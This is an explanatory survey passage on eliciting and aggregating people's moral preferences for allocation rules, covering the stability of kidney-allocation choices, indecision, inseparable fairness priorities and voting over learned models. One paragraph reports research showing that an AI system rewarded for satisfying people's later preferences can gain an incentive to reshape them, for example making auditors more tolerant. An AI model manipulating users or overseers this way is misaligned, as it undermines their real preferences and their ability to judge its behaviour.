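An allocation policy can stay in force for years, but most of the studies described so far collected each person's answers only once. If people would have answered differently a week later, the policy may enforce views that they no longer hold or never held.

Suppose someone gives a kidney to patient A, a father of two, on Monday. On Thursday, the same person sees the same two patients and chooses patient B. There are at least three possible explanations:

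- The change was noise. The person was tired on Thursday and misread the number of dependents.
- The person changed their mind for a reason. After reading about addiction on Tuesday, they decided that B's past drinking shouldn't count against him.
- The person's view stayed the same, but the situation changed. They have always wanted parents to come first until most parents on the list have had a transplant, and by Thursday most had.

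If people's answers change over time because of noise, researchers need to collect more answers. If people have changed their minds, researchers need a new rule. If people's views depend on past allocations, the model needs to include those allocations.

In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) argue that people expect moral judgements to be more consistent than tastes. Someone who calls capital punishment immoral one day and acceptable the next, without a reason, seems inconsistent in a way that someone who orders pasta one day and pizza the next does not. The researchers asked 288 people to judge six dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save five, then asked them again about a week later. Depending on the dilemma, 8–20% of participants reversed their judgement.

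### Asking the same question ten times

Boerstler and colleagues ran two kidney studies with up to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session had 60 questions, including six pairs of patients that appeared every time. The researchers changed the order of the patients and features to make repeated pairs harder to recognize. They analysed answers from the 19 people in the first study and 52 in the second who answered at least half the questions.

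Response instability is the share of a person's answers to a repeated pair that differ from their most common answer. In the larger study, it was 1% or less for pairs on which almost everyone agreed and 12–14% for pairs that divided people. Only five of the 52 participants never changed an answer.

These percentages can make people seem more consistent than they are. Someone who picks A eight times and B twice has an instability of 20%, but two of those ten answers picked at random would differ 36% of the time. A survey that includes each question only once records just one of those answers.

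Carelessness doesn't seem to be the main reason participants changed their answers. On the pairs that divided people, they took 11–14 seconds on average when they departed from their usual answer and 9–10 seconds when they didn't. Their answers were also less stable when their fitted weights gave the two patients similar scores. Some participants may have been indifferent, so they could pick either patient without changing their view.

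Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each person's answers from each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. Two models of the same person made the same prediction for 80% of pairs on average, compared with 73% for models of two different people. The models used to compare different people were fitted to all of each person's sessions, so the difference would probably be larger if both comparisons used the same amount of data.

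Even a perfectly consistent person's models would not agree on 100% of pairs, since 60 answers are too few to fit a model exactly. To measure this effect, the researchers applied a fixed rule to the same questions: choose the patient who has waited longer, break ties by dependents, and so on. Models fitted to different sessions of these answers agreed on 89% of pairs. Imperfect fitting could therefore explain about half of the apparent change in people's models, or more if real preferences are harder to fit than this rule.

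### Five sessions and 404 people

Keswani and colleagues used a similar design with more people in *Moral Change or Noise?* They invited participants to five sessions, which were about two days apart on average. Each session had 60 comparisons of patients with eight features, and six pairs appeared twice in every session. The researchers made some of these pairs harder than others by varying how many features favoured each patient:

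| Feature | Easy pair: A | Easy pair: B | Hard pair: A | Hard pair: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child dependents | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Life years gained | 15 | 10 | 10 | 15 |
| Years waiting | 1 | 7 | 9 | 7 |
| Weekly work hours | 20 | 30 | 40 | 30 |
| Drinks per day before diagnosis | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Past violent crimes | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Weight | Morbidly obese | Normal | Normal | Underweight |
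| Chance of rejecting the kidney | 10% | 3% | 2% | 1% |

In the easy pair, only life years favour A. In the hard pair, four features favour each patient.

The 6–20% instability mentioned earlier is the range of averages across the six pairs. Instability was lower for the easy pairs. Answering by coin flip would give an average instability of 34–38%, not 50%, because with only six to ten answers per pair, one answer usually comes up more often by luck. An instability of 20% is more than half of what random answers would produce.

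Participants were less stable when their fitted weights gave the two patients similar scores, when they seemed to use many features, and, to a smaller extent, when they took longer to answer. The link with similar scores could be partly an artefact, because inconsistent answers produce smaller fitted weights, which bring the scores in every pair closer together. However, Boerstler and colleagues rescaled everyone's weights to the same overall size and still found that participants were less stable when the scores were similar, so the link is probably real.

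### Changes in the fitted model

Model instability is the extent to which models fitted to different sessions of the same person make different predictions. Keswani and colleagues compared the predictions on 10,000 random pairs and corrected for agreement by chance:

model stability = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If two models agree on 80% of pairs and would agree on 50% by chance, their stability is 0.6. Stability was lower when the sessions were further apart, though only weakly (a correlation of −0.12). This pattern is better evidence of real change than disagreement alone, because errors in fitting the models shouldn't grow with the time between sessions.

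The researchers then split participants at the median of each kind of stability:

| Answers to repeated pairs | Session models | People | What happened over the sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | They started with few features and relied more and more on the most important one |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | They started with more features and also narrowed their focus |
| Unstable | Stable | 55 | They used many features throughout |
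| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | They used the most features and kept changing the weights |

People who narrowed their focus may have worked out what they cared about, or they may have become tired and started taking shortcuts. The answers would look the same either way, and the researchers didn't ask people why their answers had changed.

The last group is also hard to interpret. Its members may have judged each case on its own merits, changed their minds repeatedly, felt torn between principles, or answered carelessly. A model fitted to random answers assigns meaningless weights to all eight features, and these weights change from session to session, so someone who clicked at random would seem to have a complicated and changing moral view.

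### Predicting unstable people

Predictions were worse for people with unstable answers and models than for people who were stable in both respects. The gap in average error rate was 16 percentage points with neural networks trained separately on each person's answers and 5 points with GPT-2, an early language model, trained on everyone's answers together. Despite the smaller gap, GPT-2 made more errors than the individual networks in all four groups.

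A higher error rate also doesn't prove that a model has learned the wrong preference. If someone randomly departs from their usual answer 20% of the time, a model that captures their preference perfectly will still mispredict about 20% of their answers. An error rate that rises over time is more informative. For the least stable group, models trained on one session made more errors the further ahead they predicted, and this trend was significant for three of the four sessions used for training.

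The study lost most of its participants. Of 1,410 recruits, 1,227 passed the attention checks. Of those, 404 completed at least three sessions and 132 completed all five. The people who stayed may have been more careful than those who left, in which case the study understates how much preferences change in the general population. They may also have been more willing to click through a repetitive task for money. All of them judged hypothetical patients over days, so the results are weak evidence of how doctors' views change over years.

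### When a stable view gives different answers

The repeated pairs came with no information about earlier transplants, so they can't show how past allocations affect people's choices. Chen and colleagues studied this directly in their epidemic experiment. Their model gives each state of the epidemic the score

R = w₁ min(x₁, c₁) + w₂ min(x₂, c₂) + … + wₙ min(xₙ, cₙ),

where x is the share of a group that has received the cure, w is the group's weight, and c is the share at which the person considers the group sufficiently protected. Beyond that point, curing more of the group adds nothing to the score.

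Suppose someone gives caregivers an invented weight of 3 and cap of 40%, and elderly people an invented weight of 2 and cap of 80%. At first, caregivers come first because curing another 10% of them adds 0.3 to the score, while curing another 10% of elderly people adds 0.2. Once 40% of caregivers have the cure, elderly people take priority. The person's weights and caps haven't changed, but a model without caps would either keep putting caregivers first or treat the switch as an inconsistency.

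The model scores a plan by adding up the gains from each phase, discounted according to when they occur. It then uses the Bradley-Terry model to predict which of two plans a person will choose. Chen and colleagues asked 33 Mechanical Turk workers 20 questions each, selected by a simplified form of active learning, and asked them to explain every choice. In simulations, 20 questions were enough for reasonably accurate estimates, and further questions began to help less.

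On average, participants gave caregivers the highest priority when few people had been cured. As more people received the cure, participants gave higher priority to elderly people and those who had followed public health advice. Military personnel started slightly ahead of essential workers and the medically vulnerable but soon fell to last place. Because the sample was small, the researchers don't claim that these patterns are statistically significant.

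The average scores rose more slowly as more of each group received the cure. Chen and colleagues say this fits the intuition that extra doses bring diminishing benefits. But with positive weights, their formula can only produce scores that rise and then level off, so this pattern is weak evidence about what people think. Participants' written explanations are stronger evidence. One participant justified a choice by pointing out that many elderly and medically vulnerable people had already been cured.

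The formula also can't represent someone who wants to help a group because many of its members have died, since the only history it includes is the number of people cured in each group. Researchers could distinguish people who are responding to history from people who have changed their minds by showing them the same history in several sessions and also varying the history within each session.

### Which preference to follow

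If a person's answers change, someone has to decide which preference the policy should be based on. The options include the earlier one, the later one, an average of the two, and whatever the person would conclude on reflection.

There is good reason to follow an earlier preference over a later one when people adopted the earlier one as a safeguard. A hospital committee might set its rule in advance because it expects a moving story about one patient to sway its judgement. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who tells an AI assistant to refuse all her future requests for unhealthy food and later asks it to order fast food. But if the assistant always obeys the earlier instruction, Alice can never reverse it, even for a good reason. Carroll and colleagues call this kind of problem lock-in.

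The later preference may reflect more experience and thought, but it may also reflect fatigue, as in the kidney study, or the influence of the system itself. Carroll and colleagues show that a system designed to satisfy people's later preferences can have an incentive to make those preferences easier to satisfy. For instance, a lender whose algorithm must avoid auditors' objections could succeed by making the auditors more tolerant instead of making its loans fairer.

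Averaging a person's answers over time works well when the changes are noise, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. But if the person has really changed their mind, the average can misrepresent them. For example, if someone used to penalize patients heavily for past crimes and now thinks crimes are irrelevant, the average is a moderate penalty, which the person has never supported.

A preference held on reflection avoids some of these problems, but someone has to decide what counts as proper reflection. More information can settle disagreements caused by factual mistakes. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) points out that it can't settle a change in values that leaves the new preference no more informed or rational than the old one. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, draw attention to people's preferences about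 how their own preferences change. A researcher could therefore ask participants in advance which influences they would accept. Someone might welcome a change of view that came from talking to patients but not one that came from seeing the same advertisement ten times.

Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives for a system whose users' preferences change. Each could either encourage the system to influence users in unwanted ways or make it so cautious that it would often do nothing. The best objective therefore depends on why the preference changed, which can't be learned from repeated choices alone. For a kidney policy, averaging a person's answers is reasonable when they vary without a trend. If they move steadily in one direction, researchers should find out why before giving priority to the earlier or later answers.

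### Repeating questions

The simplest remedy is to ask some questions more than once. Boerstler and colleagues think a single session may be enough when 80–90% stability is acceptable or the answers are likely to be clear, but they advise against basing decisions as serious as kidney allocation on surveys that don't check for changes over time.

Researchers then have to decide what to do with unstable answers. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) asked ten people to repeat their comparisons of chatbot responses after three days. Slight preferences were so inconsistent that the researchers used only strong ones to test their models. Doing the same in a moral survey would remove the close cases, which are the most informative about how a person weighs one consideration against another.

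Excluding people who answer inconsistently can change the result. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, studied ratings that developers could use to train language models. One person scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. When people rated how harmful various requests were, removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests. The consistent raters' harm scores were about 13 points higher on a 100-point scale.

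Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency is biased towards leniency. Part of this pattern may come from the scale, because someone who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Filtering out inconsistent people could then remove those with moderate views. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that it is still unclear whether such filtering produces better models.

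### Giving recent answers more weight

Another remedy is to let old answers count for less. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, multiply the influence of each answer by

γ^(T − t − 1),

where T is the current time step, t is the step when the person answered, and γ is a number between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.5 and each step is one session, answers from the latest session have full weight, those from the session before have half, and those from the session before that have a quarter. Over five sessions of 60 questions, the 300 answers would have a total weight of only 116.

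This method adapted well when Son and colleagues simulated changing preferences, for example by switching the model that labelled the training data partway through. It also matched a standard method when preferences stayed the same. But these tests used large datasets for training language models, and a researcher with 60 answers per session has less data to spare. The method also assumes that newer answers are better, so if people simplify their choices because they are tired, it gives the most weight to the answers they thought about least.

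The active learning simulations described earlier point to a further difficulty, since outdated answers can also lead an algorithm to ask the wrong questions.

### Asking for reasons

Reasons could help researchers distinguish a change of mind from a slip. Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, tested a system in which a language model discusses people's judgements with them. It works like this:

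1. The person judges a few varied examples and explains each judgement.
2. The language model guesses which features the person is using and suggests others they could consider.
3. The person says whether those features matter and can revise their earlier judgements.
4. The system asks about the example it finds hardest to predict.
5. The language model uses the whole conversation to predict the person's judgements of new examples.

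In one study, 21 people judged whether a character in a simple farming simulation behaved respectfully. The system's accuracy was 68%, compared with 59% without the reflective discussion. In another study, nine people judged dilemmas about self-driving cars, and accuracy was 65% with the discussion and 53% without it. However, small neural networks trained on 30 of each person's answers about the cars reached 79%, so reasons were most useful when the system had only a few examples.

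Several participants also revised their idea of respect during the discussion, after the language model suggested features they hadn't considered. This may have been the kind of reflection researchers hope for, but the suggestions could also have steered people. Blair and colleagues didn't question participants again, so their results don't show whether the revised views lasted.

People can also describe their own reasons inaccurately. In the kidney study, Keswani and colleagues asked participants who finished all five sessions how much each feature had influenced them. These ratings differed most from the fitted models among people with stable answers, who said they used more features than their choices suggested.

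Keswani and colleagues also propose telling people when they have given different answers to the same question. A survey could show someone both answers and ask which one they stand by and why. The person might call one a mistake, explain what changed their mind, or say that either patient would be a fair choice.

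## What choices between two cases leave out

When a survey makes people choose which of two patients should get a kidney, they can't say that either choice would be fair. The survey also records which patient they chose but not how they decided. And people can't say what they want from the decisions as a whole, such as for every group to get its share of kidneys.

### Twenty people explain their choices

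For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues interviewed 20 members of the American public between January and July 2024. Participants imagined serving on a hospital committee designing rules for kidney allocation. They discussed which features of a patient should count, then made three choices, each between two patients, and explained their reasons. In one choice, the patients differed only in two features that the participant had called relevant, each favouring a different patient. The other two choices were the same for everyone and came from the study by Boerstler and colleagues, in which many people had changed their answers to them.

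Much of what participants said doesn't fit a weighted sum of features:

- Ten used thresholds or otherwise transformed a feature before using it. Some cared whether a patient had any dependents, but not how many. Others counted waiting time only from about five years, because the interviewer had told them that patients on dialysis live for five to ten years on average.
- Seven ignored or played down small differences. One set aside a two-year gap in waiting time and went by life expectancy.
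- Some let one feature change the importance of another. Two thought that child dependents mattered only if the children or the patient were young.
- When a choice was hard, some went by a single feature, while others gave each patient points.

Four participants changed their minds about a feature while discussing it. One first called work hours irrelevant, then used them as a sign of a patient's quality of life. Participants also rated five descriptions of how they had decided. Many said the best description was weighting the features, but they could say only which features mattered more, not by how much.

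These are people's own accounts, which may not match their choices, as the five-session kidney study found. Having to explain a choice may also change how someone makes it. To check whether the rules people describe match their choices, researchers have to build those rules into a model and test its predictions.

### Simplify, then compare

Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, propose such a model. It replaces each feature's value with a score from a curve that the computer learns from one person's answers. The curve can be flat for a feature the person ignores, or jump at a threshold. The model then adds up the scores and compares the two patients:

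P(A over B) = σ(Σᵢ [hᵢ(Aᵢ) − hᵢ(Bᵢ)]),

where Aᵢ is patient A's value for feature i, hᵢ is the curve for that feature, and σ is an S-shaped function like the one in the Bradley-Terry model. A linear utility is the special case in which every curve is a straight line.

Cousins and colleagues derive this formula from four conditions, or axioms:

- The order in which the patients appear makes no difference.
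- The probabilities of choosing A over B and B over C determine the probability of choosing A over C.
- For any patient and any probability between 0 and 1, there is another patient over whom the person would choose the first with exactly that probability.
- The separate effects of changing two features determine the effect of changing both.

A looser version of the last condition lets one feature, such as having dependents, alter the curves for the others.

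The researchers fitted a separate model to each of 55 people from the two studies by Boerstler and colleagues, using 70% of the person's answers to predict the rest. They also simulated five respondents who used rules of thumb from the interviews. The table shows the average share of answers that each model predicted correctly.

| Model | First study (15 people) | Second study (40 people) | Simulated respondents |
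|---|---|---|---|
| Learned curves | 90% | 90% | 89% |
| Linear (logistic regression) | 90% | 89% | 85% |
| Neural network | 89% | 86% | 87% |
| Decision tree | 83% | 79% | 82% |

The learned curves predicted real people's answers about as well as the linear model did. The curves had a clear advantage only with simulated respondents, whose rules of thumb the researchers had written.

A linear model can predict well and still misrepresent someone's view. Suppose a person gives a patient 0.6 points for having any dependents, however many, and 0.1 points for each year of waiting. A straight line fitted to patients with zero, one or two dependents gives about 0.3 points per dependent, which is a reasonable approximation for those patients. But a patient with five dependents would get 1.5 points from the model, equal to 15 years of waiting, and only 0.6 points from the person, equal to six years.

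Learned curves can reveal such thresholds. In one real participant's curves, the first dependent mattered much more than the second, and life expectancy mattered only for patients with no dependents. There is limited evidence that the curves describe the person's thinking, since they predicted 78% of that participant's answers and the linear model predicted 76%. Cousins and colleagues say user studies still need to test whether people understand and trust the models.

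The model also can't represent everything people described in the interviews. Suppose someone goes by waiting time when the gap is at least three years, and by life years gained otherwise:

| Patient | Years waiting | Life years gained |
|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 20 |
| Y | 3 | 15 |
| Z | 5 | 10 |

This person picks X over Y and Y over Z, because the waits in each pair are only two years apart, but picks Z over X, because those waits are four years apart. The axioms rule out this cycle because, like the Bradley-Terry model, they give every patient a single score. Cousins and colleagues defend the axioms as a description of how people would ideally like to decide, and acknowledge that real choices sometimes violate them. A researcher could show someone their own cycle and ask whether they want to correct it.

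### Conflict and indifference

A choice can be hard because nothing important favours either option, which Flanigan and Si call indifference, or because strong considerations favour each, which they call conflict. In their example, someone might be indifferent about whether a runaway trolley hits a plastic bag or an old sandwich, but conflicted about whether it hits their mother or 1,000 strangers. One person in the kidney interviews chose a patient who had a dependent and would gain 10 years instead of a patient who had no dependents and would gain 20, then said, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision."

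Flanigan and Si model this by adding up the evidence for each option separately. A person is indifferent if the total evidence is below some threshold. They are conflicted if the total is above it but one side's lead is only a small share of that total. Here are three invented cases, with a threshold of 0.25 for the total and 25% for the lead:

| Evidence for A | Evidence for B | Total | A's lead | State |
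|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.78 | 0.02 | Conflict |
| 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.02 | Indifference |
| 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.30 | Prefers A |

The Bradley-Terry model uses only the lead, so it treats the first two cases as identical.

Flanigan and Si also looked for signs of indecision in the 20 kidney interviews. They found at least one in 18 interviews, and in eight they found signs in two or more of the three choices. However, their definition was broad enough to include hedging and self-correction, which are common in ordinary speech. The interviewers had also deliberately picked difficult comparisons.

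### What a coin flip means

McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Indecision Modeling*, tested what happens when people can decline to choose. They asked 62 people about 15 pairs of kidney patients and let them flip a coin instead of picking a patient. Another 60 people had to pick. The first group chose to flip a coin in 275 of its 930 answers, or 30%.

Researchers might assume that forcing a choice does no harm, because undecided people will either choose at random or split the same way as everyone else. The results fit neither assumption:

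| Answers counted | Share for the more popular patient |
|---|---|
| Forced choices | 83% |
| Coin option, with each flip counted as half a vote for each patient | 77% |
| Coin option, with flips left out | 89% |

McElfresh and colleagues found that both differences from the forced group were statistically significant, though their test treated a person's 15 answers as independent, which probably overstates the certainty. The effect was much larger on some questions. On one, 54 of the 60 people who had to choose picked the same patient, but 35 of the 62 who could flip a coin did. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to the forced answers would give that patient a lead of 2.2, which looks like a strong moral preference.

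In one case the researchers describe, two patients differ only in that one has three drinks a week and the other has four. When forced to choose, people overwhelmingly picked the lighter drinker, but most preferred a coin flip when that was an option. A hospital that relied on the forced answers would always put the lighter drinker first.

McElfresh and colleagues then compared five models of why people flip a coin. In each model, a person has a linear utility and a threshold for indecision. They gave 40 random pairs of patients to 132 people who could flip a coin and another 132 who couldn't, and left out 26 people in the first group who never flipped. For the group that couldn't flip, they assumed that someone who wanted to flip either picked at random or reconsidered until they preferred one patient. They fitted each model to half of a person's answers and tested it on the rest. The table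 shows how many people each model fitted best.

| The person wants to flip a coin when... | Could flip a coin | Had to choose |
|---|---|---|
| The patients' scores are close | 29 | 26 |
| The patients' scores are far apart | 11 | 31 |
| Both patients score low | 8 | 1 |
| Both patients score high | 22 | 1 |
| Neither patient is clearly better on every feature | 0 | 2 |
| *Comparison models* | | |
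| Neural network | 30 | 61 |
| Standard logistic model | 5 | 4 |
| Random answers | 1 | 6 |

The usual assumption, that people are undecided when the scores are close, gave the best fit for only 29 of the 106 people who used the coin. The exact counts mean little, because with 20 answers to fit and 20 to test, some models will have come first by luck. Among people forced to choose, the assumption that they are undecided when scores are close had the same median fit as the opposite assumption, that they are undecided when scores are far apart. Their answers therefore gave little indication of which was right.

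Researchers who use language models instead of human respondents may also miss indecision. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) found that models including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro rarely chose the coin flip. Training four smaller models on people's answers made them choose it more often, but mostly for pairs where the person had made a definite choice.

### How reporting indecision can save questions

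A report of indecision can be more informative than a forced choice. In the earlier example, dependents have an unknown weight w and waiting time has weight 1 − w. If patient C's lead on dependents equals the other patient's lead on waiting time, a forced choice of C shows only that w is above 0.5. If the person can also answer "I can't decide", and does so when the evidence for the two patients differs by less than 25% of the total, that answer puts w between 0.375 and 0.625. Choosing C then puts w above 0.625.

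Flanigan and Si tested this idea on simulated people with five weights, using Bayesian active learning to choose the questions. With both thresholds for indecision at 0.4, letting respondents report indecision brought the total error in the weights below 0.05 after about 25 questions, on a scale where the largest possible error is 2. With forced choices, the error was still 0.16 after 100 questions, even though these respondents followed the Bradley-Terry model exactly. Discarding the undecided answers was worse, with an error of 0.34. Forced choices did better only at the highest level of indecision tested.

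Asking people whether they were conflicted or indifferent had almost no effect on the speed of learning. A survey could therefore offer a single "can't decide" button, although the distinction might still matter to someone interpreting the answers. For example, a hospital could decide either way if people were indifferent, but might need more discussion if they were conflicted.

The simulated people reported their indecision honestly, apart from some random noise. Flanigan and Si acknowledge that real people might press the button to avoid thinking, and that the benefit may be smaller when an algorithm doesn't choose the questions.

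### Two kidneys and two groups

Even someone who can always choose between two patients may have a preference that those choices can't express. Suppose a hospital has two kidneys, each of which can go to group A or group B, and a person wants each group to get one. Which group they want to get the second kidney depends on which group got the first.

Suppose a researcher tries to represent this view by scoring each decision separately and adding the scores. Let a₁ and b₁ be the scores for giving the first kidney to A or B, and a₂ and b₂ the scores for the second. The preferences then require:

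- a₁ + b₂ > a₁ + a₂, so b₂ > a₂
- b₁ + a₂ > b₁ + b₂, so a₂ > b₂

They can't both be true, so no such scores exist. Adding more patient features or using more flexible curves wouldn't help, because the score for the second kidney still wouldn't depend on what happened to the first.

### Separable and inseparable priorities

Flanigan and Si use the word "priority" for one way of ranking whole decision rules, such as "save the most lives" or "give each group one kidney". A person can have several priorities with different weights. To see what a priority implies for a single case, Flanigan and Si keep the rest of the rule fixed, change only that case and measure the change in the priority's score:

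gap = u(rule that picks A in this case) − u(the same rule, but picking B in this case).

A priority is separable if the gap never changes sign, whatever the rule does elsewhere, and perfectly separable if the gap is always the same. "Give kidneys to the patients who will live longest" is perfectly separable. A priority is inseparable if the gap favours A under some rules and B under others. It is perfectly inseparable if the gap is the same size under every rule but favours A under exactly half of them and B under the rest.

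The wish for one kidney each is perfectly inseparable. If a rule scores 1 when it gives each group a kidney and 0 otherwise, the gaps for the second kidney are:

| First kidney goes to | Score if second goes to A | Score if second goes to B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| B | 1 | 0 | +1 |

Someone who answers a question about the second kidney alone doesn't know which row applies. Flanigan and Si assume that people somehow combine the gaps across all possible rules, without treating any rule as more likely than another. The evidence for A and B is then equal, so this priority can't affect which patient the person favours. Removing it would change only how noisy the person's answers are. A researcher doesn't know beforehand how noisy those answers should be, so no number of questions about single cases can reveal the weight of a perfectly inseparable priority, even if the researcher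 knows that the person might hold it.

For example, suppose a person puts 95% of their weight on giving each group one kidney and 5% on helping group A, which includes their relatives. Their answers about single cases reflect only the 5%. A researcher would conclude that the person always favours A, and would recommend giving A both kidneys. On a scale from 0 to 1, the person would score that rule at 0.05 and a rule that gives each group one kidney at 0.975.

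Inseparability is perfect only under a symmetry that real allocation problems may lack. Flanigan and Si prove that helping the worst-off recipient is inseparable under much broader conditions, but they don't prove that it is always perfectly inseparable. People may also have beliefs about how the rest of the system works. Someone who thinks hospitals usually neglect group B might choose B in every question to restore the balance. The researcher would detect a preference but could wrongly conclude that B should get every kidney.

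### Why this matters for fairness

Group fairness measures depend on many decisions at once. In the original loan example, approving B3 would equalize the approval rates. If the lender had refused A3, the rates would already be equal, and approving B3 would create a gap. Someone who believes in demographic parity therefore can't judge B3's application without knowing how the lender decided the others.

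Flanigan and Si show that a preference for proportional shares can be badly misread. Suppose someone wants group A to get 55% of the kidneys and group B 45%. They score a rule by squaring the difference between each group's actual and target share, adding the squares and putting a minus sign in front. With two kidneys, the scores are:

| Kidneys for A | Kidneys for B | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | −0.405 |
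| 1 | 1 | −0.005 |
| 0 | 2 | −0.605 |

Giving this kidney to A improves the score by 0.6 if the other goes to B, and giving it to B improves the score by 0.4 if the other goes to A. A person who averages the two cases will lean towards A whenever they are asked about a single kidney. A model that assumes separability can fit those answers perfectly and still allocate both kidneys to A, although the person wanted a split of 55 to 45.

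Equal treatment raises a similar difficulty. Flanigan and Si define it as making the same decision in cases that differ only in a protected characteristic, such as race. If two loan files are identical except for the applicant's race, the principle requires the lender to approve both or refuse both. It doesn't favour either outcome, so a question about only one of the files can't show whether someone holds it.

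Some studies described earlier avoid this problem by asking about several decisions together. Srivastava and colleagues showed participants how two algorithms treated the same ten people, and Jung and colleagues asked how an algorithm should treat two people relative to each other. Questions about a policy's overall results can capture preferences about proportional shares, but national totals don't show whether a hospital treats matching patients alike.

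### Asking for priorities directly

Flanigan and Si propose asking people to describe in their own words how a rule should and shouldn't behave. A researcher would turn each statement into a formula, then use comparisons to learn how much weight to give each one. People would also explain their answers to the comparisons. If those explanations revealed further priorities, the researcher would reinterpret the earlier answers with the new priorities included.

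This division of work suits the people in the kidney interviews, who could give reasons but not precise weights. It could also make the result easier to check, because people would recognize their own priorities in it. Flanigan and Si have not tested the approach with people. They limit it to priorities whose weights can be learned from single-case comparisons. A perfectly inseparable priority would still require a question about the whole rule, such as whether each group should get one kidney or group A should get both.

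Turning words into formulas may be the hardest step. Suppose group B makes up 30% of the population and 50% of the waiting list. Someone who wants B to get "its fair share" could mean 30% or 50%, and might see that share as a strict requirement or as one goal among several. Flanigan and Si suggest keeping several interpretations open and asking further questions when the difference between them would change the decision.

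The approach also assumes that people will mention what matters most to them. Flanigan and Si think important priorities are likely to come up first, but some of the people interviewed about kidneys changed their views only after the interviewer asked for reasons. A weighted sum also lets a large enough gain on one priority make up for a loss on another. Some people would refuse to give up equal treatment, however many lives that might save. A researcher could check for both problems by showing people the learned rule's decisions across many cases, including pairs of matching patients, and asking what they would change.

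## Combining the preferences of people who disagree

Even if researchers learned exactly what each person wants, a hospital or lender would still need one rule for everybody. The method of combining preferences matters little when people mostly agree, but it matters a great deal when some groups consistently disagree with others, because the same people may then lose every time.

### Differences between groups

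In *Whose Preferences?*, Lerner, Dorner and colleagues (2024) looked for such differences in judgements about online comments. They recruited 1,000 people, half through Mechanical Turk and half through Prolific, a similar website. Each person saw 20 pairs of comments, many of them toxic. The two comments in a pair had nearly the same meaning but mentioned different groups, such as Catholics and women. Participants said whether it would be unfair for a moderator to delete one comment but not the other. The researchers chose the 1,500 pairs because people had disagreed about them in an earlier study, so ordinary comments might cause less disagreement.

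The table shows each group's odds of saying that a moderator could treat the two comments differently.

| Group | Compared with | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| No high school diploma | University graduates | 0.56 |
| High school diploma | University graduates | 0.79 |
| Independents | Democrats | 0.81 |
| Aged 38 or over | Under 38 | 0.85 |
| White | Non-white | 0.94 (not significant) |
| LGBTQ+ | Not LGBTQ+ | 0.94 (not significant) |
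| Men | Women | 1.01 (not significant) |
| Republicans | Democrats | 1.10 (not significant) |

Most of these gaps are modest. If 30% of graduates would allow different treatment of a pair, an odds ratio of 0.79 means that about 25% of people with a high school diploma would. The figures show that older people were more likely to want equal treatment, although the paper's discussion states the reverse. The abstract lists race and LGBTQ+ identity among the sources of disagreement, but differences between those groups were significant only when participants guessed how the average American would answer.

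Lerner and colleagues then trained classifiers on different groups' answers. They had collected too few personal opinions for this, so they used respondents' guesses about the average American's opinion. An accuracy of 50% is no better than chance.

| Classifier trained on | Accuracy for white people's answers | Accuracy for non-white people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| White people's answers | 66.5% | 58.4% |
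| Non-white people's answers | 58.1% | 55.6% |

Both classifiers predicted white people's answers at least as well as non-white people's, so training a classifier on one group's answers didn't ensure that it predicted that group best. The researchers also let classifiers trained on separate groups vote, with each group counting equally however many answers it had supplied. Voting was significantly more accurate than a single classifier for 9 of 24 combinations of gender, race, age and politics, and significantly less accurate for none. However, combining several classifiers often improves accuracy whatever their training data, so the improvement may not have come from training them on separate groups. The accuracy gap between white and non-white people grew slightly, from 6.5 to 7.9 percentage points, because accuracy rose more for white people.

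### Letting models vote

Virtual democracy extends voting models by learning a separate model of each person. The models predict how each person would rank the options in every new case, and a voting rule combines the predicted rankings (Kahng, Lee and colleagues, *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy*, 2019).

People can then influence thousands of decisions without voting on each one. Ritesh Noothigattu and colleagues had developed the approach in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017). They used 18 million comparisons from 1.3 million people on the Moral Machine, a website where people choose whom a self-driving car should save when it can't save everyone. A car in an emergency has no time to run a separate model for each person, so the researchers averaged everyone's weights into a single model.

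A charity deciding where to send food has more time and fewer voters. For *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) worked with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity whose volunteers take donated food to organizations such as food pantries and housing authorities. Sending each donation to the nearest recipient saves volunteers time, but sending it to the one that has waited longest spreads the food more evenly.

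The voters were donors, recipients, volunteers and employees. Each compared about 100 pairs of recipients, described by seven features such as their distance from the donor and when they last received food. When a donation arrives, the voters' models rank hundreds of possible recipients, and a voting rule called the Borda count combines the rankings. *The End Justifies the Mean* (Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) later analysed the weights of 19 voters from this project.

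According to *WeBuildAI*, participants were confident that the models represented their beliefs, and taking part in the design improved procedural fairness, which concerns how decisions are made. The models also predicted about 90% of comparisons correctly. But a ranking of 200 recipients contains 19,900 pairs, so a model that misjudged 10% of them would put about 2,000 in the wrong order.

### Voting rules that tolerate wrong predictions

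Kahng and colleagues asked which voting rules would give the same result with predicted rankings as with people's true ones. The Borda count gives an option one point for every option a voter ranks below it, then adds up the points from all voters. Many other rules rank each pair of options the way most voters do, whenever those majority preferences form a consistent ranking.

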